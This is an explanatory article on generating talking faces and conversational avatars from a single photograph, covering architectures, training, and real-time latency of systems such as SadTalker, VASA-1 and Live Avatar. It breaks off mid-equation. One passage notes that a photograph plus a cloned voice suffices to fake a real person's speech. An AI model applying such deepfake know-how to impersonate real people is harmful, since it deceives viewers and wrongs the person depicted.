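# Talking faces and avatars made from photographs: how they work, how people react to them, and how they are misused

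## What is a talking face made from a photograph?

Talking-face generation turns a picture of a face and a recorded or synthetic voice into a video of that face speaking. The picture, which researchers call the reference image, determines whose face appears. The speech, or driving audio, determines how the mouth moves and, more loosely, how the head, brows and eyes move. Software is called "one-shot" if it needs only a single picture of a person and no training on that person.

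A photograph shows a face at one instant from one angle. To make that face speak for a minute at 25 frames per second, the software has to produce 1,500 frames that are consistent with one another. It also has to invent what the photograph doesn't show, such as the teeth and tongue, the closed eyelids, and the side of the cheek that appears when the head turns.

*Advancing Talking Head Generation*, a survey of the field by Rakesh, Mazumdar and colleagues (2025), reports that a Google Scholar search found 15 papers from 2020 and 420 from 2024. The survey lists film dubbing, online teaching, digital avatars and video calls over very poor connections among the uses. On such a call, the sender's computer can transmit one picture and then only a description of the movements, which the receiver's computer uses to redraw the face.

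### Neighbouring techniques

News reports tend to call all of this "deepfakes", a word for AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. It doesn't cover a talking face of a person who never existed. The term describes a result that several quite different techniques can produce.

Face swapping replaces the face in a video with another person's, frame by frame, and keeps the original body, setting and performance. So somebody has to act the scene, whereas talking-face generation needs neither an actor nor footage.

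Software can also copy one person's movements onto another person's face, which researchers call reenactment. The input is a photograph and a "driving video" of a performer. In the typical design that Rakesh and colleagues describe, the software finds key points on the face, follows their paths through the driving video and bends the photograph to match, while another component fills in areas not visible in the photograph. They count this as talking-head generation too, and generating the images is much the same problem as in systems driven by audio. The practical difference is that reenactment needs a person in front of a camera, while an audio-driven system can use speech from a chatbot at any hour.

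Re-dubbing, the technique needed for film dubbing, changes only the lips in an existing video to match a new soundtrack. The result is easier to get right because the head movements, blinks and lighting are real, but re-dubbing requires video of the person.

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person, but no picture, to produce synthetic speech that imitates them. Most talking-face software accepts any audio, including a cloned voice, a stock synthetic voice, an impressionist's voice or a genuine recording. A photograph and a cloned voice are enough to make a video of someone saying words they never said.

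### From a question to a moving face

A conversational avatar is a generated face that speaks a chatbot's replies in a live exchange, such as when a hotel guest asks a support avatar for a late check-out. It usually runs on a chain of four programs.

1. Speech recognition turns the guest's voice into text. It also has to work out when the guest has stopped talking, which is harder than it sounds, because people pause in the middle of sentences. Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe combines the two jobs: according to 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*, it transcribes speech as it happens and detects when a speaker has finished.
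2. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads the text and writes a reply. It may look up the booking first.
3. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound.
4. Face generation takes the sound and the reference image and produces the video frames, which have to reach the screen in step with the voice.

In *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (2026), Sidney Primas, founder of the avatar company LemonSlice, describes the generated face as a visual layer for voice agents, with extra software to keep everything synchronised. In his account, the face comes last, so a developer with a working voice agent can add one without rebuilding the rest.

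Delays add up along the chain because each program waits for the one before it, so developers pass along a few words or a short slice of sound at a time instead of finished sentences. The chain also loses information. A plain transcript does not record that the guest sounded annoyed, and a face generator that receives only sound has no access to the conversation.

Some newer systems combine the stages for this reason. In Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent, the speech model outputs a stream of tokens, small coded units of speech. Muse uses the same tokens to synthesise the voice and drive the face, which keeps lips, expression and voice in sync, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *能和Muse打视频电话了！网友整活，自建动态虚拟形象、让AI角色扮演* (2026). Other work addresses what the face should do while the user is talking. Meta's Dyadic Motion Models take the speech of two parties, either of which may be a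 language model, and generate gestures and listening behaviour for an avatar.

### What a diffusion model does

Many recent face generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to real examples, such as video clips, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise in each one. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's estimate to remove part of it, until a clean sample is left. The network also receives the photograph and the audio as conditions, which steer the result towards that face and those words. These denoising steps are separate from the frames of the video, and Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, number the two separately. A program can clean up a whole stretch of frames together, over many steps. It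 can work on pixels, on a compressed version of the video, or on a sequence of motion codes, which are short lists of numbers that describe the expression and head pose in each frame but not whose face it is. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same photograph and speech give different performances.

### A short history

Six earlier systems show how the present ones developed. Over the 27 years they span, the software went from needing a body of footage of its subject to needing one picture.

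Christoph Bregler, Michele Covell and Malcolm Slaney published *Video Rewrite* in 1997. Their program sorted existing footage of a speaker by speech sound, selected mouth images to match a new soundtrack, and blended them back into the footage. They demonstrated it on film of John F. Kennedy, among others. It could only recombine mouth shapes that the speaker had already made on camera, so it could not work from a photograph.

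Twenty years later, in *Synthesizing Obama* (2017), Supasorn Suwajanakorn, Steven Seitz and Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman trained a neural network on 17 hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses. The network learned which mouth shapes went with which sounds, and the program drew a new mouth and lower face into existing video of him. The results were convincing for their time, but the method worked only for Obama, and few other people had that much well-lit footage of themselves facing a camera.

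*Wav2Lip* (2020), by K. R. Prajwal and colleagues, removed the need to train on each individual. It could match any face to any speech because the researchers first trained a separate network to detect whether lips and sound matched, then used its output to correct the generator. But it was a re-dubbing tool that redrew only the lower half of the face, at low resolution. When given a still photograph, it moved the mouth but left the head still.

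*SadTalker* (2023), by Wenxuan Zhang and colleagues, produced head motion, blinks and lip movements from one photograph and an audio track, using a 3D model of the face as an intermediate step. According to Rakesh and colleagues, earlier methods that worked only on flat images did not capture the head's three-dimensional structure, which made the movement look less real. *SadTalker* had trouble with teeth and did not control emotion or gaze direction.

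Two diffusion-based systems from 2024 drew attention outside the field. *EMO*, from Linrui Tian and colleagues at Alibaba, generated video frames directly from a photograph and audio, without an intermediate 3D face, and its portraits could sing as well as talk. It was slow, and because nothing explicitly controlled the body, stray hands sometimes appeared. *VASA-1*, from Sicheng Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, applied diffusion to motion codes instead of images, which made it fast enough for live use, at up to 40 frames per second on a single graphics card. It could not show anything below the torso, handled hair and clothing poorly, and could not react to a listener.

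### Where people meet these faces now

In autumn 2026 two of the largest technology companies put live generated faces into products, for rather different audiences.

Google launched its version on 24 September. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, promise "near real-time visual presence" for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It is meant for customer service and interactive walkthroughs. McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*, reports that the avatar adapts its lip movements and expressions as it switches among 97 languages, and that it can carry out a task in the background during a conversation, such as checking a guest into a hotel. Only subscribers to Gemini Enterprise, Google's offering for businesses, can get it, so the public will see it as the face of a company's customer support.

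Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for consumers, in early September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) listed the option to create an avatar for the agent. On 5 November Meta added live conversation in the United States, on mobile, web and Mac, with a face supplied by a model called Muse Realtime Avatar. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) says the avatar's expressions and gestures follow the tone of the conversation and change while the user is still talking. Users can choose voice alone, show the avatar beside the text, or fill the screen with it. Meta plans to bring the voice conversations to its AI glasses and to Muse Charm, a portable device, but does not mention the avatar in those plans.

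According to IT之家's *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子* (2026), which attributes the figures to Meta, the video is upright, 448 by 768 pixels at 25 frames per second, and the first sound and picture of the reply arrive about 870 milliseconds after the user stops speaking. The resolution is well below that of an ordinary phone video, and the delay is several times the usual gap between speakers in conversation. Early users quoted by 智东西 liked how the voice matched the face. One who talked to Muse daily, sometimes for over an hour, complained that it often repeated itself after an interruption and sometimes cut in before a sentence was finished. These comments come from a few posts on X from the first day or so, so they are weak evidence of how common these faults are.

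Neither launch clearly lets users upload a photograph and talk to it. Muse starts with a cartoon character named Jolly, and IT之家 reports that users can replace it with people, animals or other characters. The examples 智东西 collected are a white dog in a green coat, a blue-haired anime character and a red-haired cartoon woman. A human face is therefore possible, but Meta does not say in its announcement whether users can start from a photograph, let alone one of someone else. For Google's launch, McNeal mentions no way for the person in the conversation to supply a face.

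Some companies that sell finished videos animate a photograph, and others film a person. In 2022 the Israeli firm D-ID opened a service in which a customer could upload a photograph, type a script and receive a clip of that face speaking it. Synthesia, in London, built its stock presenters by filming paid actors who had licensed their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, voice and manner. Users face far fewer restrictions outside the commercial services. The code for *Wav2Lip* and *SadTalker*, two research systems, is public, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it on any photograph.

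## How does software make one photograph speak?

Software can turn a photograph and a recording into a video in two ways. Motion-code systems first describe how the face should move with a short list of numbers for each frame, then use a separate program to draw the face moving that way. Video-diffusion systems use a large video generator to produce the video directly from the photograph and the sound. Motion-code systems came first and need much less computing power, while video-diffusion systems produce fuller movement, including hair, hands and clothing.

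### Turning a face into 70 numbers

A seven-second reply at 25 frames a second needs 175 frames. At 512 by 512 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, the video holds about 137.6 million values. Most of them repeat what the photograph already shows, since the hair, collar and wall look much the same throughout. The main changes are in the expression and the position of the head, which a 3D face model can describe in 70 numbers per frame. That makes 12,250 numbers for the whole clip, about 11,000 times fewer than the pixel values.

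The 3D face model, or "3D morphable model", is a statistical summary of scans of many people's heads. Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter introduced the idea in 1999. Zhang, Cun and colleagues (2023), in *SadTalker*, use a version that comes down to one line:

S = S_mean + a·U_id + b·U_exp

S is the shape of one face, stored as the positions of thousands of points on its surface, and S_mean is the average face. U_id is a set of 80 directions in which people's faces differ from that average, and a is a list of 80 numbers giving how far to go in each. U_exp and b do the same for expression, with 64 directions and 64 numbers. Changing b while keeping a fixed makes the same person talk, frown or yawn. Six more numbers give the rotation and position of the head, which together with the 64 for expression make up the 70.

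A separate network estimates all of these numbers from the photograph. A person's bones don't change during speech, so the software doesn't have to predict a, only b and the six pose numbers. One motion sequence can therefore drive anybody's face. The model describes only the skin, so the program that draws the frames has to add the teeth, tongue and hair.

### How SadTalker gets from sound to a moving face

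Sound determines some movements much more than others. To say "p", a speaker has to close the lips, but can do it while nodding, looking away or sitting still. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained separate predictors for expression and head pose, so that the weak link between sound and head movement would not interfere with learning the strong link between sound and lips.

For each frame, the expression predictor, ExpNet, takes in 0.2 seconds of sound as a chart of its energy at each pitch. An encoder condenses the chart, and one more layer turns the result into the 64 expression numbers. ExpNet also receives the photograph's expression numbers, which tie the prediction to this face and carry its mood into the video. The last input is a blink signal between 0 and 1, because speech gives little clue about when the eyes close.

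Expression numbers measured from real footage mix lip movement with the speaker's other facial movements, many of them unrelated to the sound. To get a training target for ExpNet in which only the lips move, the researchers ran Wav2Lip, an older re-dubbing program, on a single still frame and measured the expression numbers in its output. During training, a lip-reading network checked that the mouth matched the words, and ExpNet learned to blink from a comparison of points around the eyes. The lip movement came out clean, but the target contained almost none of the brow and cheek movement of real speech.

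Many different head movements can suit the same speech, so the pose predictor, PoseVAE, has to produce variety. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress examples into a small random code and rebuild them from it. A new random code then produces a new but plausible example. PoseVAE processes 32 frames at a time and predicts how far the head moves from its pose in the photograph, which keeps the head from drifting over a long video. It also takes the audio as input so that the movement can follow the rhythm of the speech.

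The renderer then turns 70 numbers into a picture. Zhang and colleagues adapted face-vid2vid, a reenactment program that bends the photograph to follow 3D key points in a driving video. An audio-driven system has no such video, so they trained a small network to turn the motion numbers into key-point positions. It takes in the numbers for 27 consecutive frames together to keep the movement stable. They trained the renderer on more than 100,000 videos of 1,251 people, at only 256 by 256 pixels.

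### VASA-1's home-made motion code

A fixed set of 64 expression directions limits the facial expressions a system can produce. *VASA-1*, from Microsoft (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), instead uses a neural network that learns its own motion code from video. The network splits a picture of a face into four parts: a 3D block of features recording what the head looks like from the front, a code for identity, a code for head pose, and a code for "facial dynamics", which covers the lips, brows, gaze and blinks together. A decoder turns the four parts back into a picture.

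These parts are not labelled in the training videos, so the researchers trained the network to keep them separate by swapping them between frames. If A and B are two frames from a video of one person, giving B the head pose of A should produce the same picture as giving A the expression of B, because both results should have A's pose and B's expression. Training penalises any difference between the two. If the pose code included part of a smile, for example, the pictures would differ. Without this penalty, the network had trouble with sidelong glances and lopsided mouths, which tend to occur along with a tilted head.

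A second penalty helps keep the person recognisable. The system applies a stranger's movements to a face, and a face-recognition network checks that the result still looks like the same person. The penalty raised the average recognition score from 0.72 to 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

With a motion code in hand, one network generates all the movement. SadTalker's separate predictors have no counterpart here. A diffusion transformer, meaning a denoising network whose elements exchange information with one another, produces pose and facial dynamics together for a whole stretch of frames. Its training minimises the average of

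‖X − H(X_t, t, C)‖²

where X is a motion sequence measured from real video, X_t is the same sequence with noise added at level t, and H is the network's estimate of the clean sequence. C stands for the conditions. The main one is the driving audio, in the form of features from a speech-recognition network. The rest are the direction of gaze, the distance of the head from the camera, an optional push towards some emotion, and the last few frames of the previous stretch, so that the joins don't show.

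Diffusion helps because the same sentence can be performed in many ways. A network trained to give the single answer with the lowest average error tends to average those performances, so if people nod at a certain point about half the time, it produces a feeble half-nod. A diffusion model produces one particular performance in each run.

The sound still needs some extra emphasis. At every denoising step the program runs the network with the audio and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

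result = (1 + λ) × (with audio) − λ × (without audio)

If the network predicts a mouth opening of 0.6 with the audio and 0.2 without it, the result at the standard setting, λ = 0.5, is 0.8. This method, classifier-free guidance, noticeably improves the match between lips and sound. Xu and colleagues also tried λ = 2 and found that strong settings made the mouth gape on loud sounds and the head jitter in fast speech.

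The motion network has about 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the face encoders and decoder have about 200 million. These networks are small by current standards, which is why VASA-1 runs fast. The researchers trained it on roughly 500,000 clips in about ten days on a workstation. The system has trouble with hair and clothing because the decoder can move only what the codes describe, and they describe a face. Details such as skin texture can also stay fixed on the screen while the head moves.

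### Generating the video itself

Xu and colleagues suggested that a stronger "video prior", meaning general knowledge of how things move on film, might fix the hair and clothing. Video-diffusion systems start with such a prior. Their developers take a large model that already generates video from a written description and train it further to match a photograph and a soundtrack. Kandinsky Lab released two such models with open code in October, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 21 billion. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) describes them in unusual detail.

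Denoising 137.6 million pixel values directly would be far too slow, so a separate network, an autoencoder, first compresses the video. It merges every four frames into one and every block of eight by eight pixels into one location with 16 numbers. This reduces the seven-second reply to roughly 2.9 million values, about 47 times fewer than the pixel values but still more than 200 times as many as the motion codes. The Kandinsky models work in chunks of five seconds, so this reply would take two.

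The program cuts each compressed chunk into small patches called tokens, 32,768 of them at 512 by 512 pixels. In every layer of the network, each token exchanges information with every other token in the chunk, a process called self-attention. This is how the earrings and the shadow on the neck move when the head turns. Self-attention also takes up most of the computation, because 32,768 tokens make about a billion pairs and the larger model runs 60 layers at each denoising step.

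The sound enters through cross-attention. The usual formula is

output = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Each video token supplies a query (a row of Q), and each slice of audio supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The program compares the query with all the keys, divides the results by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, and converts them into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the audio values to the video token. The program learns that lips follow speech during training, without a programmed rule. Sound helps it predict the clean picture around the mouth but hardly at all on the wall behind, and training strengthens the connections that help.

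Without a time limit, this arrangement could match a "b" with a mouth that closes two seconds later. The Kandinsky models therefore let each video token draw only on sound from its own moment, a span of about four frames or 0.16 seconds. Eighteen of the larger model's 60 layers take in audio, and these are closer together towards the end of the network. If a picture shows two people, the voice can also move the wrong mouth. MultiTalk, an earlier system, addresses this by giving matching labels to each voice and its speaker's region of the picture.

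Cross-attention is common but not essential. According to *Lip Forcing* (2026), OmniAvatar converts the sound into numbers in the same format as the video tokens and adds them directly to the noisy video as it enters the network.

Developers hold the identity steady in several ways:

- In the Kandinsky models, the tokens of the reference image join the same sequence as those of the video, so every patch can draw on the photograph in every layer. The photograph gets a time position well outside the chunk, which discourages the model from snapping back to its pose whenever a new chunk begins.
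- OmniAvatar attaches a copy of the reference image to every frame.
- *MegaAvatar* (2026) adds a face-recognition network. It turns the face into a compact signature, which enters the generator through cross-attention layers of its own. The purpose is to limit identity drift, the gradual slide of a generated face away from the photograph.

Drift is a particular risk in long videos because the model builds each new chunk on frames it generated itself, so a small error can grow. The Kandinsky models carry forward about 4.8 seconds of their own output, with older frames in coarser form, and receive the original photograph again for every chunk.

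Faces also need extra weight in training. In a half-body shot the face may fill only a few per cent of the picture, so a network can have a low overall error while drawing the mouth badly. Kandinsky Lab added a second penalty for errors on the face. Its weight is 0.04 divided by the share of the picture that the face covers, kept between 0.15 and 2.5, so a face covering 2% of the frame gets a weight of 2 and one covering 16% gets 0.25. In earlier runs with a fixed weight, the lab noticed that the model framed people more and more tightly as training went on.

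The advantage of this approach is that it can produce movements no one listed in advance. The larger Kandinsky model can make a person gesture as well as talk, and a written prompt sets how the person speaks and what emotion they show. The movements it can produce still depend on the training footage. The lab kept only clips in which software could follow one face without a break, to be sure that the voice belonged to that face. This tends to exclude fast head turns and hands passing in front of the mouth.

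The larger Kandinsky model takes far more computation than VASA-1. It has about 740 times as many parameters as VASA-1's motion network, and Kandinsky Lab trained it on 256 graphics cards at once. Guidance doubles the computation in every denoising step, as it does in VASA-1, but each pass through the Kandinsky model is much larger. The lab also trained a faster copy of the model to imitate the original in 16 steps without guidance, which cut the total generating time by a factor of 5.4. *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (2026) compresses the video much more heavily before denoising it, and reports generation more than 25 times as fast as large diffusion-based portrait models at similar or better visual quality.

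Some designs combine the two routes. In *MegaAvatar*, one network turns the photograph and the audio into movements of SMPL-X, a parametric model of the whole body, and a video-diffusion model generates video that follows those movements. Users can also supply the body movements themselves, which is hard to do in a system without an explicit motion stage.

### Building a 3D head from one picture

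The systems described so far produce a flat video from one camera position. Games and virtual reality need a head that the viewer can look at from any side. Two recent systems turn a single photograph into such a head, made of a cloud of "Gaussians", which are soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a graphics card can draw quickly from any angle.

One photograph is not enough to fit such a cloud of Gaussians, so *VASA-3D* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates more images. It uses VASA-1 to animate the photograph with movements from up to ten hours of other people's video, then treats the resulting frames as if they were real footage of the subject. The Gaussians are attached to FLAME, a 3D head model similar to the one in SadTalker. FLAME's expressions come from scans of only a few hundred people, so a second set of small networks shifts and recolours each Gaussian according to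 VASA-1's richer motion code, which comes from footage of about 9,500 people.

Fitting one head takes about 18 hours on four data-centre graphics cards, after which the head can run live. The 3D head copies any mistakes VASA-1 makes about the subject's teeth or profile. It also has no back, because the generated footage never shows the back of the subject's head.

In *AudioLift*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) avoid both the hours of fitting for each person and the 3D face model. They argue that such compact models handle extreme expressions poorly and leave out things like hats. Their video-diffusion model generates five synchronised videos of the talking head, one from the front and four from oblique angles. It processes all five together, so that self-attention keeps them consistent. A second network then converts the five frames for each moment into Gaussians in a single pass.

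The five views never agree perfectly, and the mismatches show up as floating fragments and doubled surfaces. Jiang and colleagues trained the second network on real multi-camera footage in which they had deliberately distorted every view except the frontal one, which removed most of the debris. The cameras were in front of the speakers, so for the back of the head the network learned to imitate rear views from an existing reconstruction program. These views had a low weight in training, and the stated aim was a back that is "plausible, rather than subject-exact". If the photograph hides a ponytail, the 3D head will include it only by luck.

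### What one photograph leaves out

The same problem commonly arises with teeth. If the person in the picture has closed lips, the software adds teeth that look right for a face of that kind. The same goes for a dimple that appears only when the person laughs. Strangers will see nothing wrong, but a sister might.

A photograph doesn't record a person's mannerisms, so the software can't reproduce them. In SadTalker, PoseVAE takes a code for the style of head movement. The supplement to *SadTalker* (2023) shows that this code selects one of the 46 people in the data that trained the motion predictors, so the head in the photograph moves like one of theirs. VASA-1's motion network receives no information about the face. Photographs of two different people, with the same recording, settings and starting noise, would get the same nods and blinks at the same moments. In a video-diffusion system,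 the photograph does reach the network that produces the movement, so an old man may move differently from a teenager, but the network learned that difference from videos of other old men and teenagers.

The generated movement can reflect the real person in one way, by following their emphasis and pauses, if the driving audio is a genuine recording of their voice or a good clone.

HeyGen, a company that sells avatar videos, argues in *Avatar V* (2026) for giving the model more footage of the person. Its model uses a whole reference video, from a few seconds to several minutes long. A longer video shows more of how the person smiles, how they pace their speech and how far they open their mouth. A separate motion stream in the network learns their style of movement, since two people saying the same words move their mouths differently.

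In HeyGen's own test, on 36 cases in which every system produced a usable video, a face-recognition network scored the likeness of Avatar V's output at 0.840, compared with 0.861 for real footage of the same people and 0.732 for OmniHuman 1.5, which animates a single picture. The two systems also differ in size and training data, so the test doesn't show how much of the large gap between them comes from Avatar V's extra footage. The face-recognition score also doesn't measure mannerisms, the main thing HeyGen says a still picture lacks.

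### Is one photo enough for a compelling character?

On 9 November, the Seattle company Nuance Labs launched Emma, a conversational avatar that attracted wide attention online. Its *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) states, "You can't zero-shot a compelling character from a single photo," where "zero-shot" means without any training on the person. The company reasons that a model trained on many people produces either an average expression, which is muted, or the textbook version of an emotion, which is cartoonish. Emma's face and voice come instead from recordings of an actress listening, reacting and speaking. The company then designed a set of habits, such as a long blink for emphasis and eyes that wander and come back, and trained Emma to use them.

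In the *Newsweek* article *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, Skinner identifies the actress as a real person, Courtney Goffney, who won the part in an audition and says that strangers now recognise her in public. Goffney would not discuss how the company made the avatar, so Nuance Labs is the only source for the account of the recordings. Strangers recognising her is weak evidence for that account, since a photograph captures a face well enough for people to recognise it.

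Meanwhile, other companies have been moving to single photos. LemonSlice's *What is a real-time avatar?* describes a 20-billion-parameter model that takes one picture, with no training on the person, and puts the character into a live video call. Tavus (2026), another avatar company, introduced a similar feature in May and says a picture is quicker to make than a recording and easier to adjust for lighting and framing. In one of its examples, though, a sales prospect starts from a headshot "before a recording session is on the calendar", which suggests that customers go on to book the recording. Six days before Emma's launch, Google made a similar change for finished clips. Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, reports that users of its video editor can now make an avatar of themselves by uploading a photo, which previously took a long process in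 Gemini.

One-shot systems produce talking, responsive characters, and businesses think they are good enough to sell. Nuance Labs offers only thin evidence on whether the characters are compelling. It shows short clips of joy, sadness and anger from Emma beside clips from an unnamed real-time generator, but it chose both sets of clips and sells one of the two systems. It does not report a fair test, which would keep the voice and language model the same, give one version of the character a face built from recordings and the other a face built from a single photo, and let people talk to both for long enough to notice their habits.

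The claim is strongest for a real person. A photograph of Goffney does not show her long blink, and software cannot recover it from the photograph. An invented character has no real mannerisms to match, so a designer could make some up and add them through controls that one-shot systems already have, such as VASA-1's settings for gaze and emotion or the written prompt in the Kandinsky models. Those controls are crude compared with an actress's performance, and they would have to produce the same mannerisms throughout a long conversation.

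## How does the face respond during a live conversation?

The generators described so far work from a complete recording. They can use the whole sentence to generate each lip movement, refine the result over dozens of denoising steps, and take minutes to produce a few seconds of video. In a live conversation, the end of the sentence may not exist yet, and the generator must produce frames at least as fast as they play, usually 25 a second.

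Early one-shot systems were far too slow for that. When the developers of a tutoring avatar tested SadTalker, it took 143 seconds to make a 7-second video on a Titan XP, a 2017 graphics card (*VTutor*, 2025). Speed depends heavily on the computer and the settings. *uTalk* (2023) reports about 41 seconds for a clip of the same length, which is still six times slower than playback. *UniTalker* (2025), on a newer card, needed about five seconds to draw every 25 frames, which its developers called acceptable for offline or "semi-real-time" use.

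A program that needs the next three seconds of sound before it can draw the current frame will be three seconds late on any computer, however fast, so developers have had to change how the generators work.

### Avatar Forcing: one block at a time

INFP, an earlier conversational system, generates motion codes quickly, but its network processes each frame using every other frame in the window, including later ones, so it must collect more than three seconds of conversation before it can begin. In January, *Avatar Forcing* (Ki, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replaced this design with a network that relies almost entirely on past information.

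Their system starts from a photograph, which an encoder splits into an identity code and a motion code. During the conversation it receives three more inputs: the avatar's own voice, the user's voice, and the user's expressions and head movements, which it converts into motion codes too. One layer of the network combines the user's voice with the user's movements, and another combines the result with the avatar's voice. The rule for generating the avatar's motion is

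p(m) = ∏ p(m_i | m_1, …, m_(i−1), c_1, …, c_i)

Here m is the whole performance, m_i is the avatar's motion at step i, and c_i stands for the three inputs at that step. The probability of the performance is the product of the probabilities of the motion at each step, and each step's probability depends only on earlier motion and on inputs that have already arrived. If the user smiles at step 12, the smile can influence the avatar from step 12 onwards.

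The program generates video in blocks of ten frames, or 0.4 seconds. Each frame can use information from any other frame in its block. When Ki and colleagues prevented blocks from using any information from later ones, the motion jittered where blocks met, so they let each block use information from the next two frames, or 80 milliseconds of video. This smoothed the joins.

Each new block needs information about the earlier ones. The program stores the keys and values that its attention layers computed for those blocks, and discards the oldest when the store is full. With this "KV cache", the program doesn't have to reprocess the earlier conversation for every block, and the work per block stays the same however long the user talks.

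Generating the motion took about 500 milliseconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with 3.4 seconds for INFP. The 500 milliseconds cover only that stage, after the sound has been converted into the features the neural network uses. Speech recognition, the language model, speech synthesis and the network connection add further delay.

The avatar responded quickly but was still a poor listener. People in the available recordings of listeners mostly sit still, so a network trained on them learns to produce little motion. There is also no single correct reaction to a smile or a sigh. Ki and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a method from language model training that uses pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. They made the pairs without human judges. The better example was the motion of the real person in the recording, and the worse one came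 from a talking-face model that received only the avatar's voice and so could not react to the other person.

The team then measured how closely the avatar's movements followed the user's, and compared this with how closely the real listener's did. Preference training cut the difference from 0.042 to 0.003 for expression and from 0.146 to 0.036 for head pose, where 0 would match the real listener. A version that didn't receive the user's movements as input stayed still when the user smiled in silence, because it had no sound to react to.

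In a study with 42 participants and 12 sets of videos, over 80% preferred Avatar Forcing to INFP overall. INFP's code is not public, so the Avatar Forcing team compared against its own rebuild, which may be weaker than the original. The participants also judged recorded clips, and someone who enjoys a lively listener in a short clip may tire of its nodding after talking to it for twenty minutes.

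### Cutting 80 network passes to four

Avatar Forcing handles motion codes, which are small. A video-diffusion model has far more to compute, and Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Live Avatar*, set out to run one with 14 billion parameters live. They report the effect of each change:

| Setup | Graphics cards (H100) | Frames per second | Seconds to first frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 80 network passes | 1 | 0.29 | 45.5 |
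| Distilled model, 5 passes | 1 | 3.66 | 4.56 |
| Denoising steps spread across cards | 4 | 10.16 | 4.73 |
| Extra card to turn compressed video into pixels | 5 | 20.88 | 2.89 |
| Lower-precision arithmetic and faster code | 5 | 45.2 | 1.21 |

The largest gain on a single card came from distillation, which means training a faster copy of the model, as Kandinsky Lab also did. Live Avatar uses a method called distribution matching distillation, in which the copy, called the student, generates a clip in four steps. One network estimates how to change that clip to make it look more like the original model's output, and another estimates how to change it to look more like the student's own typical output. Training adjusts the student using the difference between the two estimates. The student learns to produce the same kind of video as the original without imitating each of its steps, and it doesn't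 need guidance.

Han, Markovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Distillation Needed* that distillation favours the original model's most common outputs, so the student model's outputs are less varied. A conversational avatar trained this way could repeat the same few gestures.

Spreading the steps across cards makes the generator work like an assembly line. Each card always performs the same denoising step, then passes the block to the next card and starts on another. Blocks finish more often, but each one still has to go through every step. As the table shows, this change nearly tripled the frame rate, but the first frame came slightly later than on a single card.

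*Avatar-Forever* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs a larger model, with 22 billion parameters, at 27.2 frames per second on one H100. It also uses four denoising steps, and its picture is larger, at 768 by 512 pixels compared with Live Avatar's 720 by 400. Part of the speed comes from a cache. The current block changes at every denoising step but the past frames do not, so the program processes those frames once, at the first step, and reuses the results for the rest. The cache cut the time to generate a 30-second clip from 38.85 seconds, which is too slow for live use, to 26.71 seconds.

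Avatar-Forever is about three times as fast per card as Live Avatar. The difference affects cost, because Live Avatar needs five expensive cards to produce one video stream. The gap looks much larger in Li, Ma and colleagues' own comparison, where Live Avatar took 53 seconds to produce a 5-second clip. That is about 2 frames per second instead of 45, probably because they ran it without splitting the work across five cards.

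### Frame rate is not latency

A frame rate above 25 per second means the video won't stall once it has started. Users also want to know the latency, which is the delay before the avatar responds, but papers on "real-time" avatars often report only the frame rate. Huang and colleagues say in a footnote that "real-time" in their paper refers to throughput, not conversational delay. Avatar-Forever's "latency" figures are the time needed to generate an entire clip, such as 4.24 seconds for a 5-second video, not the delay before the face starts to move.

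Han and colleagues at Meta found that ARTalk, a motion-code system, computes 30 seconds of facial motion in 0.3 seconds but takes 4.20 seconds to show its first frame. It processes sound in four-second windows and begins each with a rough summary of the whole window, so it can't start until all four seconds have arrived. Computing the window adds about 0.04 seconds, and a smoothing filter adds another 0.16.

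The calculation assumes that sound arrives at the speed of speech, as it does from a microphone. Speech synthesis can run faster than playback, so a chatbot's voice can be ready sooner and the avatar's lips can start earlier. The user's voice and face can only be captured in real time, so an avatar that needs four seconds of the user's behaviour before it reacts will return a smile after the user has stopped smiling.

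The same trade-off appears within Live Avatar. Reducing its denoising steps from four to two leaves the frame rate at 45.2 frames per second but shortens the wait for the first frame from 1.21 seconds to 0.68. Huang and colleagues kept four steps because the lips matched the sound noticeably better. They estimate the total delay, including network transport, at about three seconds, which they say is still too slow for seamless conversation.

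People respond much faster, usually leaving a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers, according to a 2015 research review by Stephen Levinson and Francisco Torreira. Preparing even a short utterance takes more than 600 milliseconds, so people must start planning an answer while the other person is still talking. A chain of programs that waits for silence before starting the language model cannot plan ahead this way. Live Avatar's three seconds are about 15 times the human gap, and Muse's 870 milliseconds are about four times.

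Animating the face does not have to be the slow part of a live conversation. Han and colleagues' own system, FaceGAN, produces its first frame of motion in 83 milliseconds, not counting the time needed to convert the sound and draw the picture. FaceGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to generate motion while others are trained to distinguish it from real motion. It generates each frame in a single pass, without denoising.

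Single-pass generators had a known weakness: their faces either jittered or barely moved. Han and colleagues trace it to the random numbers that give each performance its variety. Facial motion is mostly slow, so a good generator should produce almost nothing at high frequencies. They show that if a generator works only from the past and draws a fresh random number for every frame, then

σ² ≤ ε^δ

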